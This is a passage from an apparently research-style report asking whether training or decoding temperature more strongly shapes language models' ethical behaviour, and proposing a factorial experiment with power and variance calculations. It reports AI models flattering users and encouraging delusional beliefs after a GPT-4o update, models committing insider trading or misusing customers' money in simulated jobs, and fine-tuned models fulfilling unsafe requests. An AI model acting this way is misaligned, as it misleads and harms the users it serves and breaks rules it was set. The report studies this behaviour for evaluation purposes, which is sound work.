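If the provider fixes the temperature for everyone, evaluators and businesses use the same value, which removes the mismatch that Henselmans and Prinzhorn warned about. Whoever runs an open-weight model can still choose the temperature, and the two models that responded most strongly in the insider-trading test, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 235B, are open-weight.

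### A training update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

The best-known natural experiment on the effects of training began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

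In an explanation published on 2 May, OpenAI attributed the change mainly to training. It trains its models with reinforcement learning on several rewards, and for this update it had added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers to better ones. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

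The reinforcement learning formula shows how a modest new reward could do this. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a flattering answer or a frank one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the main reward favours the frank answer by 0.2, training reduces the chance of flattery to 12 per cent. If user ratings then favour the flattering answer by 0.3, the total reward favours flattery by 0.1, and the chance rises to 73 per cent. The numbers are invented, but temperature cannot produce this kind of reversal when one token decides the answer.

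OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. The new version's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI did not use a specific test for sycophancy when deciding whether to release a model, and it went ahead. The user trial was also poorly suited to finding this fault, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly.

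User complaints made the problem obvious within days. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and then restored the earlier model.

The timing is strong evidence that the update caused the change, but it does not show that the new reward was responsible, because the update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It did not publish the rate of sycophantic answers before and after the update, so the size of the change cannot be compared with the 48-point temperature effect in DeepSeek V3.1.

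Withdrawing the update did not eliminate sycophancy. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested four OpenAI models and two Claude models in June and early July 2025. Sycophancy was a problem to some degree in all of them except OpenAI's o3. The more extreme cases, in which a model encouraged apparently delusional beliefs, were especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. The April update therefore probably strengthened a tendency that many models already had.

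In those extreme cases, the model usually began by questioning the belief and suggesting that the user seek help, then became encouraging after a few more messages, a change that a test of single replies would miss. The researchers tested the models through the API, and they warn that many of their findings will not apply to ChatGPT, which may have extra instructions and safety filters.

### Faults in Claude's token selection

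The closest natural experiment on decoding came from faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic investigated and published a report in September describing three overlapping faults.

One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. The other two affected how the software chose tokens. A configuration error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so answers to English prompts could have Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the hardware, caused the step that finds the most likely tokens to return the wrong candidates for some requests.

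Anthropic had a related problem in December 2024, when its software occasionally dropped the most likely token at a temperature of 0. Greedy decoding then picked a less likely token, which is another reason answers at that setting can vary.

In principle, such a fault can change a model's output more than temperature can. In the example with four possible openings, "Yes" has a probability of 50 per cent and "No" has 30. If the software drops "Yes" and rescales the rest, "No" becomes the most likely opening, at 60 per cent. The same fault could remove the first word of a refusal that the model would otherwise give almost every time. The model might still refuse, because many of the remaining tokens could also begin a refusal.

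Anthropic's report describes a loss of quality but no change in Claude's ethical behaviour. This is only weak evidence that its ethical behaviour stayed the same, because the company's routine evaluations did not clearly show even the loss of quality. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It might also reach the same moral verdict despite one badly chosen token, but testing this would require running moral scenarios on the faulty software.

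OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed an error in how they encoded images. In its *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI says the error worsened performance on visual tasks and advises developers to rerun evaluations that use images. It mentions no ethical effect, and the error involved neither training nor token selection.

### Why these cases cannot rank the two influences

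A training update changed ChatGPT's ethical behaviour, and faulty token selection apparently did not change Claude's, but the two episodes are not directly comparable because companies retrain their models often and usually keep decoding settings within a narrow range. OpenAI updated the model behind its "chat-latest" name four times between late June and late November 2026, while Claude Fable 5.1 runs only at temperature 1 on Amazon's service. Training therefore has many more opportunities to cause visible failures, and would probably cause more of them even if a large change in temperature were just as harmful.

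Companies also tend to change several things at once. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model yet" and says it respects the limits of its tasks. Compared with an older model that could run without reasoning, Astra has different weights, always reasons and does not accept a custom temperature. OpenAI also monitors it for misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. If a business moved to Astra and saw fewer violations, it could not tell which change was responsible.

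The public is also more likely to hear about failures that almost anyone can recognise in their own conversations, such as excessive flattery. If an update raised the rate of a rare violation from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent, a million uses would produce about 300 violations instead of 100, but most of the people affected would see only one and have no reason to suspect that the rate had tripled. The provider would detect the increase only if it could already recognise that violation and compared the rates before and after the update.

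## A controlled experiment that would rank the influences

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of training, reasoning mode and decoding settings, can separate their effects. The plan below uses one model small enough to retrain many times. The numbers in the plan are proposals, which researchers should adjust after a pilot study.

### What to vary

The experiment starts from one open-weight base model, so differences between its later versions cannot come from size or pretraining text. The researchers give it five kinds of post-training:

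| Recipe | Training |
|---|---|
| General | Ordinary questions with good answers |
| Safety | The general examples, plus examples of honest conduct and of refusing harmful requests |
| Reinforcement | The safety recipe, then reinforcement learning that rewards good conduct |
| Business | The safety recipe, then harmless customer-service examples |
| Placebo | The safety recipe, then the same customer-service questions with the model's own answers |

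The placebo measures the effect of the training procedure when the examples contain nothing new. The idea comes from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), in which Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless general-purpose questions. The model fulfilled many more unsafe requests after training on human-written answers than after training on its own, so the new content caused most of the decline in safety.

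Every recipe includes the same reasoning examples, so every checkpoint can answer with reasoning on or off. The researchers repeat each recipe with five random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the starting values of any added weights. This produces 25 checkpoints.

Each checkpoint runs at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. At each temperature above 0, it runs once with top-p at 0.9 and once at 1. Top-p makes no difference at temperature 0, where decoding is greedy, so there are seven decoding settings, or 14 with reasoning on and off.

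The experiment uses 12 scenarios. Six are simulated jobs in which the model can take a prohibited action, and these measure violation rates. The other six ask for a moral judgement with an agreed answer, and these measure accuracy. All 12 also measure how consistent the verdicts are. Several scenarios are needed because performance on one poorly predicts performance on another. Libert and colleagues scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.99 in a scenario about a chemical spill and 0.21 in one about a financial service, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines consistency with other requirements.

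Each scenario has five paraphrases, each with 87 different sets of names and dates, which makes 435 prompts per scenario. Every checkpoint answers every prompt once at each setting. Varying the prompts matters most at $T = 0$, where greedy decoding on a carefully controlled machine would give 435 identical answers to a single repeated prompt. To measure agreement between repeated runs, one version of each paraphrase is run another 20 times.

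The whole experiment needs about 2.2 million answers, which is large but not unreasonable. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) reports about 656,000 simulations testing whether 12 models would misuse customers' money.

### Why the training run is the unit of replication

Training involves chance, so the same procedure can produce noticeably different models. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, using five random seeds for each combination. After four passes through one dataset, the five Llama models fulfilled between 73 and 82 per cent of 440 unsafe requests. This was the largest gap in the experiment, and part of it came from random sampling of the answers. Even so, anyone who trained only one model could have got either figure.

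Collecting more answers from one checkpoint doesn't solve this problem. Suppose two recipes are equally safe, with an average violation rate of 10 per cent, and the rates of individual checkpoints vary by seed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A researcher trains one checkpoint with each recipe and collects 10,000 answers from each. The two checkpoints' rates will typically differ by several points because of their seeds, while the standard error of the difference from sampling the answers is only 0.4 points. A test that treats the answers as independent evidence about the recipes will therefore show a significant difference about 85 per cent of the time, even though the recipes are equally safe.

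With $S$ training runs and $n$ answers from each, the variance of a recipe's average violation rate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Sn}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $p$ is the violation rate. More answers shrink only the second term. More training runs shrink both. If $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is 3 points and $p$ is 7.5 per cent, five runs with 435 answers each give a standard error of about 1.5 points. Increasing the answers to 10,000 each lowers it only to 1.3, while ten runs with half the original number of answers would lower it to 1.1.

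Under the same assumption, five seeds per recipe would usually be enough to detect a difference of about seven points between two recipes, and three seeds would usually be enough to detect one of about ten. Current work often uses three seeds. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for example, averages each result over three. Three seeds are much better than one, but moderate training effects are still hard to detect with so few.

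The choice of training data adds further variation. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B with the originals. In many categories of misalignment, the standard deviation across versions was larger than the average shift. Because one fine-tuning recipe cannot represent fine-tuning in general, the plan includes several.

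The experiment will usually measure the effect of temperature more precisely than the effect of training, because each checkpoint runs at every temperature and can be compared with itself. If one seed produces a model that is five points worse at all temperatures, those five points cancel out when the researchers subtract its rate at $T = 0$ from its rate at $T = 1$, but they remain in a comparison between recipes. A significant temperature effect and a non-significant training effect would therefore not prove that temperature matters more. To rank the two, the researchers need to compare the sizes of the effects and the uncertainty in each.

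### Dividing the variation between the factors

A simple way to rank the factors is to calculate their variance shares. The following example is invented and has two checkpoints and two temperatures:

| Violation rate (%) | T = 0 | T = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 5 | 45 | 25 |
| Checkpoint B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 23 | 12.75 |

The two checkpoints average 25 and 0.5 per cent, each 12.25 points from the overall average. The two temperatures average 2.5 and 23 per cent, each 10.25 points from it.

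These two effects do not fully explain the table. If they simply added together, checkpoint A's rate at $T = 0$ would be $12.75 + 12.25 - 10.25$, or 14.75 per cent, but it is actually 5 per cent, 9.75 points lower. Adding the effects also gives a figure 9.75 points too high or too low for each of the other three cells. This discrepancy is the interaction, which arises because temperature adds 40 points to A's rate but only one point to B's.

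Squaring the three distances gives their contributions to the variance:

$$12.25^2 = 150.1, \qquad 10.25^2 = 105.1, \qquad 9.75^2 = 95.1$$

They add up to 350.2, of which training accounts for 43 per cent, temperature for 30 per cent and the interaction for 27 per cent.

These are shares of the variation between the four rates, not between individual answers. At any one setting, some answers contain a violation and others do not. In this example, that randomness makes up 69 per cent of all the variation between answers. Including it would reduce the shares to about 13 per cent for training, 9 per cent for temperature and 9 per cent for the interaction.

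It would also be wrong to attribute the 69 per cent to temperature. If a model committed violations in half its runs at every temperature, its answers would vary a great deal, but changing the temperature would have no effect on how often it did so.

### How the chosen range decides the ranking

Suppose the researchers had tested only temperatures from 0 to 0.2, where checkpoint A's rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent and B's stays at zero. The distances from the overall average of 3.75 per cent become 3.75 points for training and 1.25 points each for temperature and the interaction. The squares are 14.1, 1.6 and 1.6, so training now accounts for 82 per cent of the variance and the other two for 9 per cent each, even though the models and their response to temperature are the same as before.

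How much the models' training differs matters just as much. If the researchers replaced B with a near-copy of A that violates 4 per cent of the time at $T = 0$ and 40 per cent at $T = 1$, temperature's share would be 99 per cent. The result also depends on how often each setting is used. If nine-tenths of real use is at $T = 1$, weighting the original rates accordingly raises training's share from 43 to 85 per cent.

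| Version of the example | Training (%) | Temperature (%) | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, T = 0 and 1, equal weights | 43 | 30 | 27 |
| A and B, T = 0 and 0.2, equal weights | 82 | 9 | 9 |
| A and a near-copy, T = 0 and 1, equal weights | 1 | 99 | Under 1 |
| A and B, T = 0 and 1, with 90% of use at T = 1 | 85 | 8 | 7 |

Real comparisons have the same problem. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026) reports that temperature affected how closely GPT-4o's choices followed expected utility, a standard theory of rational choice, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a weaker effect or none. In a series of gambles, GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity to expected utility was 110 at $T = 0$, 84 at $T = 1$ and 52 at $T = 1.5$. Claude was tested only up to $T = 1$, the highest temperature Anthropic allowed. Over that range, the evidence that GPT-4o's sensitivity fell is also weak, with a 79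 per cent probability that it was higher at $T = 0$ than at $T = 1$. Some of the apparent difference between the models may therefore come from the different temperature ranges.

The ranges should come from actual use. Providers could supply them from their request logs, but there seems to be no public survey of the temperatures businesses choose. Published tests are a poor substitute, since Fraser and colleagues found that safety benchmarks use temperatures anywhere from 0.01 to 1. Until better data exist, the experiment could reasonably include temperatures of 0, because evaluators use it, 0.7, because Libert and colleagues chose it to mimic real use, and 1, because it is a common default.

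The training recipes need the same justification. The general and safety recipes differ by a large change a developer might make, and the safety and business recipes by a smaller one an ordinary company might make.

Researchers should also report the effect of each realistic change in percentage points, because a reader can use that number without knowing what else was in the experiment. In the original example, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 adds 40 points for checkpoint A and one for B. Replacing A with B removes five points at $T = 0$ and 44 at $T = 1$. These four numbers are much more useful than the three variance shares to a user choosing a checkpoint and temperature.

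### Percentage points, log-odds and models that never violate

The ranking can also change with the unit of measurement. In percentage points, a rise in the violation rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent is much smaller than a rise from 45 to 55 per cent. On a log-odds scale, the first rise is almost six times as large as the second, because it multiplies the odds of a violation by about 10, while the second multiplies them by about 1.5.

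Log-odds are undefined when a model never violates, because zero has no logarithm. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of violations and non-violations in each cell. If the original example had 300 runs in each cell, this would give training 73 per cent of the variance, temperature 27 per cent and the interaction less than 1 per cent. With 3,000 runs and the same observed rates, the shares would be 68, 31 and 1 per cent. The shares now depend on the number of runs, because zero violations in 3,000 runs implies a much lower rate than zero in 300.

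The interaction nearly disappears in log-odds because most of the original 27 per cent came from measuring in percentage points, a scale on which checkpoint B had little room to move. Percentage points are still the better main measure for deciding what to deploy, because they give the number of extra violations per hundred uses. Log-odds are more useful for studying how the model works.

A standardised effect size, which divides a difference by the spread of the answers, would be misleading here because temperature changes the spread. If two checkpoints rate an action 4.0 and 3.8 on average, the standardised difference is 0.5 when the standard deviation is 0.4. If a lower temperature reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, the standardised difference rises to 2, even though the average ratings have not changed. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025)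 ran models at several temperatures for this reason.

No scale helps if every checkpoint has a rate of zero at every setting, though finding no violations in 435 answers does not rule out a true rate as high as 0.7 per cent. The same problem occurs when rates are near 100 per cent. Biancotti and colleagues found no significant difference when they lowered the temperature, but at the default setting three of their models already misused the money in at least 98 per cent of runs, so those rates could hardly have risen.

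One remedy is to vary the stakes. In a scenario where a model could recommend a more expensive service to a confused pensioner, Libert and colleagues raised the price in five steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the service 96 per cent of the time at the lowest price and 2 per cent at the highest. Researchers could run a pilot study to find stakes at which the checkpoints do not all score 0 or 100 per cent. They should still report results at the extreme levels, because including only scenarios where scores change easily would exaggerate how much either factor matters in ordinary use.

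Another remedy is to read the probability of the prohibited action directly from the model. This can distinguish a rate of 0.01 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent without tens of thousands of runs. If the model reasons first, the researchers must sample many reasoning texts and average the probability of the action after each one. The method works best when a single token identifies the action.

### How many answers are enough

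The number of answers depends on the smallest difference that the researchers want to detect. To tell two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart with 80 per cent power, which means detecting a real difference four times out of five, each cell needs approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

answers, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the power. For rates of 5 and 10 per cent, $\bar p$ is 0.075. The sum in brackets is about 1.04, its square is about 1.09, and dividing by $0.05^2$ gives about 435.

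The same five-point difference is harder to detect near the middle of the scale, where telling 45 from 50 per cent takes about 1,565 answers per cell. Interactions are harder still. Finding that temperature's effect is five points larger in one checkpoint than in another takes about twice as many answers per cell, because the calculation combines the sampling error of four rates instead of two.

The formula accounts only for random variation in the sampled answers. If violation rates differ between paraphrases with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over five paraphrases has a standard error of about nine points as an estimate for all possible wordings. Sampling more answers to the same five paraphrases would not reduce that error. It affects comparisons between temperatures less, because each temperature is tested with the same paraphrases, but a broad claim about a model's violation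 rate would need more than five.

A pilot can show where extra effort is worthwhile. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied a safety test in which other models graded the answers. The original design used one grading prompt and one grader. Using three of each would reduce the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three graders and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

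### Controls

The researchers should run the model on their own machines, because some services ignore or rescale the requested temperature. They should still check that the setting works, for example by calculating the next-token probabilities for one prompt from the softmax formula, drawing a thousand tokens at each temperature and comparing the frequencies with the calculation. They should also keep the decoding settings the same when they switch reasoning on.

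The experiment needs to vary the order and labels of the options in a balanced way. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated an earlier study of how models would resolve unavoidable self-driving car accidents. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's apparent moral preferences. If one option always comes first, a recipe that teaches the model to prefer the first option will appear to have changed the model's ethics.

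Before collecting any answers, the researchers must decide how to treat incoherent or unusable ones. In Messing's analysis of a multiple-choice knowledge test, prompt wording accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance. That figure excludes one prompt that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, which left many answers cut off. Including that prompt and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70 per cent.

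The rule for handling incoherent answers matters even more in a temperature experiment, because high temperatures produce more of them. Suppose 100 answers include 10 violations and 20 incoherent texts. Discarding the incoherent texts gives a violation rate of 12.5 per cent, while counting them as non-violations gives 10 per cent. It is best to fix one rule for the main result and also report the rate under the other, with the number of incoherent texts.

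The experiment should record refusals as a separate category. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) marks the variation between runs as undefined if a model gives fewer than two valid answers. Otherwise, a model that refused to answer could look perfectly consistent.

Software can detect a prohibited action in the simulated jobs. Graders of written answers should see only the final answer and should not know which recipe, temperature or reasoning mode produced it. The experiment needs several graders because the choice of grader accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in Messing's safety test. If graders give scores, the researchers should also check whether their conclusion depends on the cut-off. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* found that moving the cut-off for a misaligned answer from 50 to 90 changed the rates but not the pattern before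 and after fine-tuning.

Finally, the scenarios should be new and unpublished, so that no model can have learned the expected answers in training. The scenarios Libert and colleagues wrote may no longer qualify, because they have since published their code.

### The closest existing experiments

Fraser and colleagues came closest to this design. They fine-tuned instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two datasets with five seeds each, and tested the resulting models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. In every case, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of unsafe requests that the models fulfilled. Raising the temperature also increased the average share for the Llama models, though the results for individual seeds overlapped. It had no visible effect on the Mistral models.

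For these models, harmless fine-tuning had a more consistent effect than temperature. But Fraser and colleagues used min-p sampling at 0.1, which discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. Like the top-p threshold in the teacher study, this rule may have hidden part of temperature's effect. The experiment also did not vary reasoning or wording.

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) offers a partial comparison. Its main results compare original models, run at a temperature of 0 where possible, with fine-tuned models run at the default, so temperature and training changed together. A further test ran the fine-tuned models at 0 as well. They then nearly always or never refused on a given prompt. Those trained on people's yes-or-no decisions still refused less often overall than the original models, averaging 54.2 per cent for OpenAI's and 61.7 per cent for Google's.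 Temperature therefore does not explain the whole difference.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) designed an experiment to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's, with three seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency for irrelevant numbers to influence an estimate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

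If ethical behaviour follows the same pattern as cognitive biases, an experiment with one base model would miss the largest part of training's influence. Adding a second base model and swapping the fine-tuning data between the two would address this but double the cost. However, cognitive biases may be a poor guide, because developers rarely target them in post-training as directly as they target harmful requests.

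Biancotti and colleagues compared existing models without changing their training. They asked models to play the head of a failing financial firm and varied seven features of the prompt, including regulation and attitude to risk. Each feature had three levels, and they tested all 2,187 combinations 25 times each. In the basic version, misuse of customers' money ranged from 10 per cent of runs for o1-preview to 100 per cent for GPT-4o. The features explained much more of the behaviour of some models than of others, so the effect of the prompt depended on the model. Most of the features would also affect a human's decision, so varying them changes the situation as well as the wording.

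Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The choice of model accounted for 41 per cent of the variance in originality, the prompt for 36, their interaction for 12 and repeated runs for 11. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for only 4 per cent and repeated runs for 34. The shares differed this much between two measures of the same answers, so researchers should not expect one ranking of influences to hold for violations, accuracy and consistency.

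Every model ran only at its default setting, so the 11 and 34 per cent measure the randomness that remained at that setting, not the effect of temperature. Messing's finding that temperature contributed negligibly to safety scores applies only to the graders' temperature, because the answers were already fixed.

In its study of political bias, *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) does well to separate variation caused by the model's token probabilities, which depends on temperature, from variation caused by language, wording and answer format. *Brittlebench* (2026) shows why this is necessary. Its simplified calculation can include some variation between runs in the estimate for prompt changes, so the paper treats that estimate as an upper limit.

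| Study | Changes in training | Changes in temperature | Changes in prompt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues | Two datasets, five seeds | 0 and 0.7 | None | Unsafe requests fulfilled |
| Itzhak and colleagues | Two datasets, three seeds | None | None between conditions | Cognitive biases |
| Biancotti and colleagues | None | Default and a lower value | Incentives and circumstances | Misuse of money |
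| Libert and colleagues, main study | None | None | Paraphrases, stakes and permissions | Decisions by agents |
| Haase and colleagues | None | None | Ten prompts | Creativity |
| Messing, safety test | None | Graders only | Grading prompts | Safety grades |

None of these studies crosses training, temperature, reasoning and wording for an ethical outcome.

### What the results would mean

The researchers should decide in advance which changes they will compare. The most useful temperature change is probably from 0 to 0.7, because a company may test a model at 0 and run it at 0.7. For training, they could use the change from the general recipe to the safety recipe and the change from the safety recipe to the business recipe.

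The results would support the claim that training matters more if both training changes altered violation rates and accuracy by more than the temperature change did. The difference would have to exceed the uncertainty from training seeds and appear at every tested temperature, with reasoning on and off. If only the safety training had a larger effect than temperature, the claim would hold for major changes by developers but not for routine fine-tuning by businesses.

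The claim would fail if the temperature change had the larger effect in most checkpoints and scenarios. It would also fail if the recipes differed no more than repeated runs of one recipe while temperature clearly changed the violation rate. A larger temperature effect on agreement between identical runs would not refute the claim, since temperature directly controls that randomness.

A mixed result would mean that the question needs a separate answer for each model. In the invented example, someone running checkpoint A at $T = 0$ would change the violation rate by 40 points by raising the temperature to 1, but by only five points by switching to B. Someone running A at $T = 1$ would change it by 40 points by lowering the temperature to 0 and by 44 by switching to B. For someone running B at $T = 1$, lowering the temperature to 0 would change it by one point and switching to A would change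 it by 44. Training has a slightly larger average effect than temperature, at 24.5 points against 20.5, but that average would mislead the first user.

The clearest sign that the answer depends on the model would be if a higher temperature increased violations after one training recipe and reduced them after another. Unlike the interaction in the example, this reversal would appear whether the researchers measured effects in percentage points or log-odds. It would have to recur across the seeds of each recipe, because a reversal between two single checkpoints could come from chance variation in training.

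## How far results from a few models generalise

Even this experiment would cover only models derived from one base model. Published studies usually cover more models than that, but still only a handful of those that exist. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, note that a single leaderboard hosted over 2,000 models. Anyone who draws conclusions about language models in general is treating the tested models as a sample and needs to decide which population it comes from.

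Results from a few models could be generalised to every model that exists, or to the models people use, weighted by how much they use them. Suppose temperature strongly affects one of ten models, and that model handles half of all requests. The share of models strongly affected is 10 per cent if each model counts equally, but 50 per cent if models are weighted by use. Neither figure matters much to a business that has already chosen its model, because it can test that model directly.

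The main studies did not choose their models at random. Jiang and colleagues picked large, medium and small models, with and without reasoning. For their main experiment, Libert and colleagues could use only models whose providers offer fixed versions through standard APIs. Calculations that assume random sampling therefore understate the uncertainty.

### Two models out of six

In the insider-trading sweep, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 235B broke the law much more often as temperature rose. They were two of the six models with a published pattern, so the best single estimate of the share of models that behave this way is one third, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 78 per cent.

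The lower end is the share $q$ at which six randomly chosen models would include two or more responsive ones only 2.5 per cent of the time:

$$1-(1-q)^6-6q(1-q)^5 = 0.025$$

This gives $q = 0.043$. The upper end, 0.777, is the share at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time.

Running each model more often would hardly narrow the interval, because it would not add any models. The 300 runs at each temperature already leave little doubt that DeepSeek responded. If 20 out of 60 models had responded, the interval would narrow to between 22 and 47 per cent.

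The count of two out of six is also uncertain. Without GPT-5, whose requested temperatures may have had no effect, it becomes two out of five, with an interval from 5 to 85 per cent. If Llama 3.3 70B, which has no published pattern, were added and responded strongly, the count would be three out of seven, with an interval from 10 to 82 per cent. Even if none of the six had responded, up to 46 per cent of all models could still respond.

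### Fourteen entries from six developers

The 14 entries in the teacher study are not all independent models. Six come from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from DeepSeek and one each from four other developers. Two of the Qwen entries use the same weights, Qwen3-235B, one with reasoning on and the other with it off.

Pollsters face a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, who tend to give similar answers. The usual correction, which the statistician Leslie Kish set out in 1965, estimates how many independent observations would be equally informative:

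$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries, $r$ is the correlation between two entries from the same cluster, and $m$ is the size-weighted mean cluster size. To find $m$, we average the size of the cluster that each entry belongs to. Six entries belong to a cluster of six, four to a cluster of four and four to clusters of one, so

$$m = \frac{6 \times 6 + 4 \times 4 + 4 \times 1}{14} = 4$$

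The plain average of the six cluster sizes is only 2.3, which would understate the problem because most entries are in the large clusters.

With a correlation of 0.5, the 14 entries carry as much information as $14/2.5$, or 5.6, independent models. The standard error of an average over the entries is then 58 per cent larger than it would be if they were independent. The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation:

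| Correlation within a developer | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 0.08 | 11.3 |
| 0.24 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.1 |

Grouping the models by developer is also a simplification, because DeepSeek made its two small distilled models by training Meta's Llama models on R1's output. Putting these two in a separate Llama cluster lowers $m$ to 3.4 and raises the equivalent number to 6.3.

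### How similar related models are

The correlation between models from the same developer, calculated from the teacher study's results at T = 0, is about 0.24 for harmful replies and −0.3 for moral stage in English. The second is negative because Alibaba and DeepSeek each had some models that scored near 2 and others that scored above 2.5. Only these two developers have more than one entry, so both estimates are very imprecise, and the study's scores do not establish a correlation of 0.5.

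Larger studies confirm that related models are more alike than unrelated ones, but often only slightly. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. In the smaller group, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Coming from the same company raised this agreement by about two percentage points in the smaller group and seven in the larger. Sharing an architecture raised it by eight points in the larger group.

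Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family, based on only two pairs of models, and 0.39 between families. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 open-weight models estimate unknown quantities and could not tell whether models were more similar within families than between them.

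When we generalise to today's models, only the extra similarity between models from the same developer makes the sample less informative, because whatever all models share is part of the population average we want to estimate. In Kohli's data, this extra similarity is $(0.437-0.389)/(1-0.389)$, or about 0.08, which would make the 14 teacher entries as informative as about 11 independent models.

But shared mistakes are weak evidence that models respond to temperature in the same way. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) is a closer parallel. It ranked adjectives by how much they affected each model when used in a prompt. The rankings had correlations near zero between model families, but 0.44 between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o mini. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) also found that models from the same provider expressed more similar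 values than models from different providers, and *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found the same pattern in opinion biases. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore plausible for ethical behaviour, but it could easily be half that.

Similarity between all models does matter when researchers use several of them to grade answers. Kohli's nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, so they were worth only 2.2 independent votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges were worth about two votes by the same measure. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 barely changed Kohli's result, while asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9 votes. Agreement between several model graders is therefore weaker confirmation of a moral or safety score than their number suggests.

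### From one scenario to another

Results may also fail to carry over from one situation to another. In their main experiment, Libert and colleagues tested nine models in three simulated jobs at a temperature of 0.7. In one job, the model plays an agent that detects a chemical leak and can intervene without its manager's approval. In another, the agent can recommend a more expensive service to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks about its data policies, and the agent can either answer or just link to the published policy.

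Each scenario had five wordings and five levels of stakes, with 100 runs of every combination. Another 1,000 runs per scenario included information that made one option clearly right, such as a manager's permission to intervene.

The researchers then calculated four scores, including stability and monotonicity. Stability measures how little the rate of the chosen action changes between wordings. Monotonicity measures whether the rate moves in one direction as the stakes rise. If the rate goes from 10 to 30, 20, 60 and finally 90 per cent, its rises and falls add up to 100 percentage points and its net change is 80, so the monotonicity score is 80 divided by 100, or 0.8, before a correction for chance.

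Decisiveness is the average of $1-4p(1-p)$ over the levels of stakes, where $p$ is the rate of the action. It is 0 when a model acts in half its runs and 1 when it always or never acts. The remaining score, Pareto viability, is $2c-1$, where $c$ is the share of runs in which the model picks the clearly right option. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

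| Model | Chemical leak | Financial service | Elderly customer |
|---|---|---|---|
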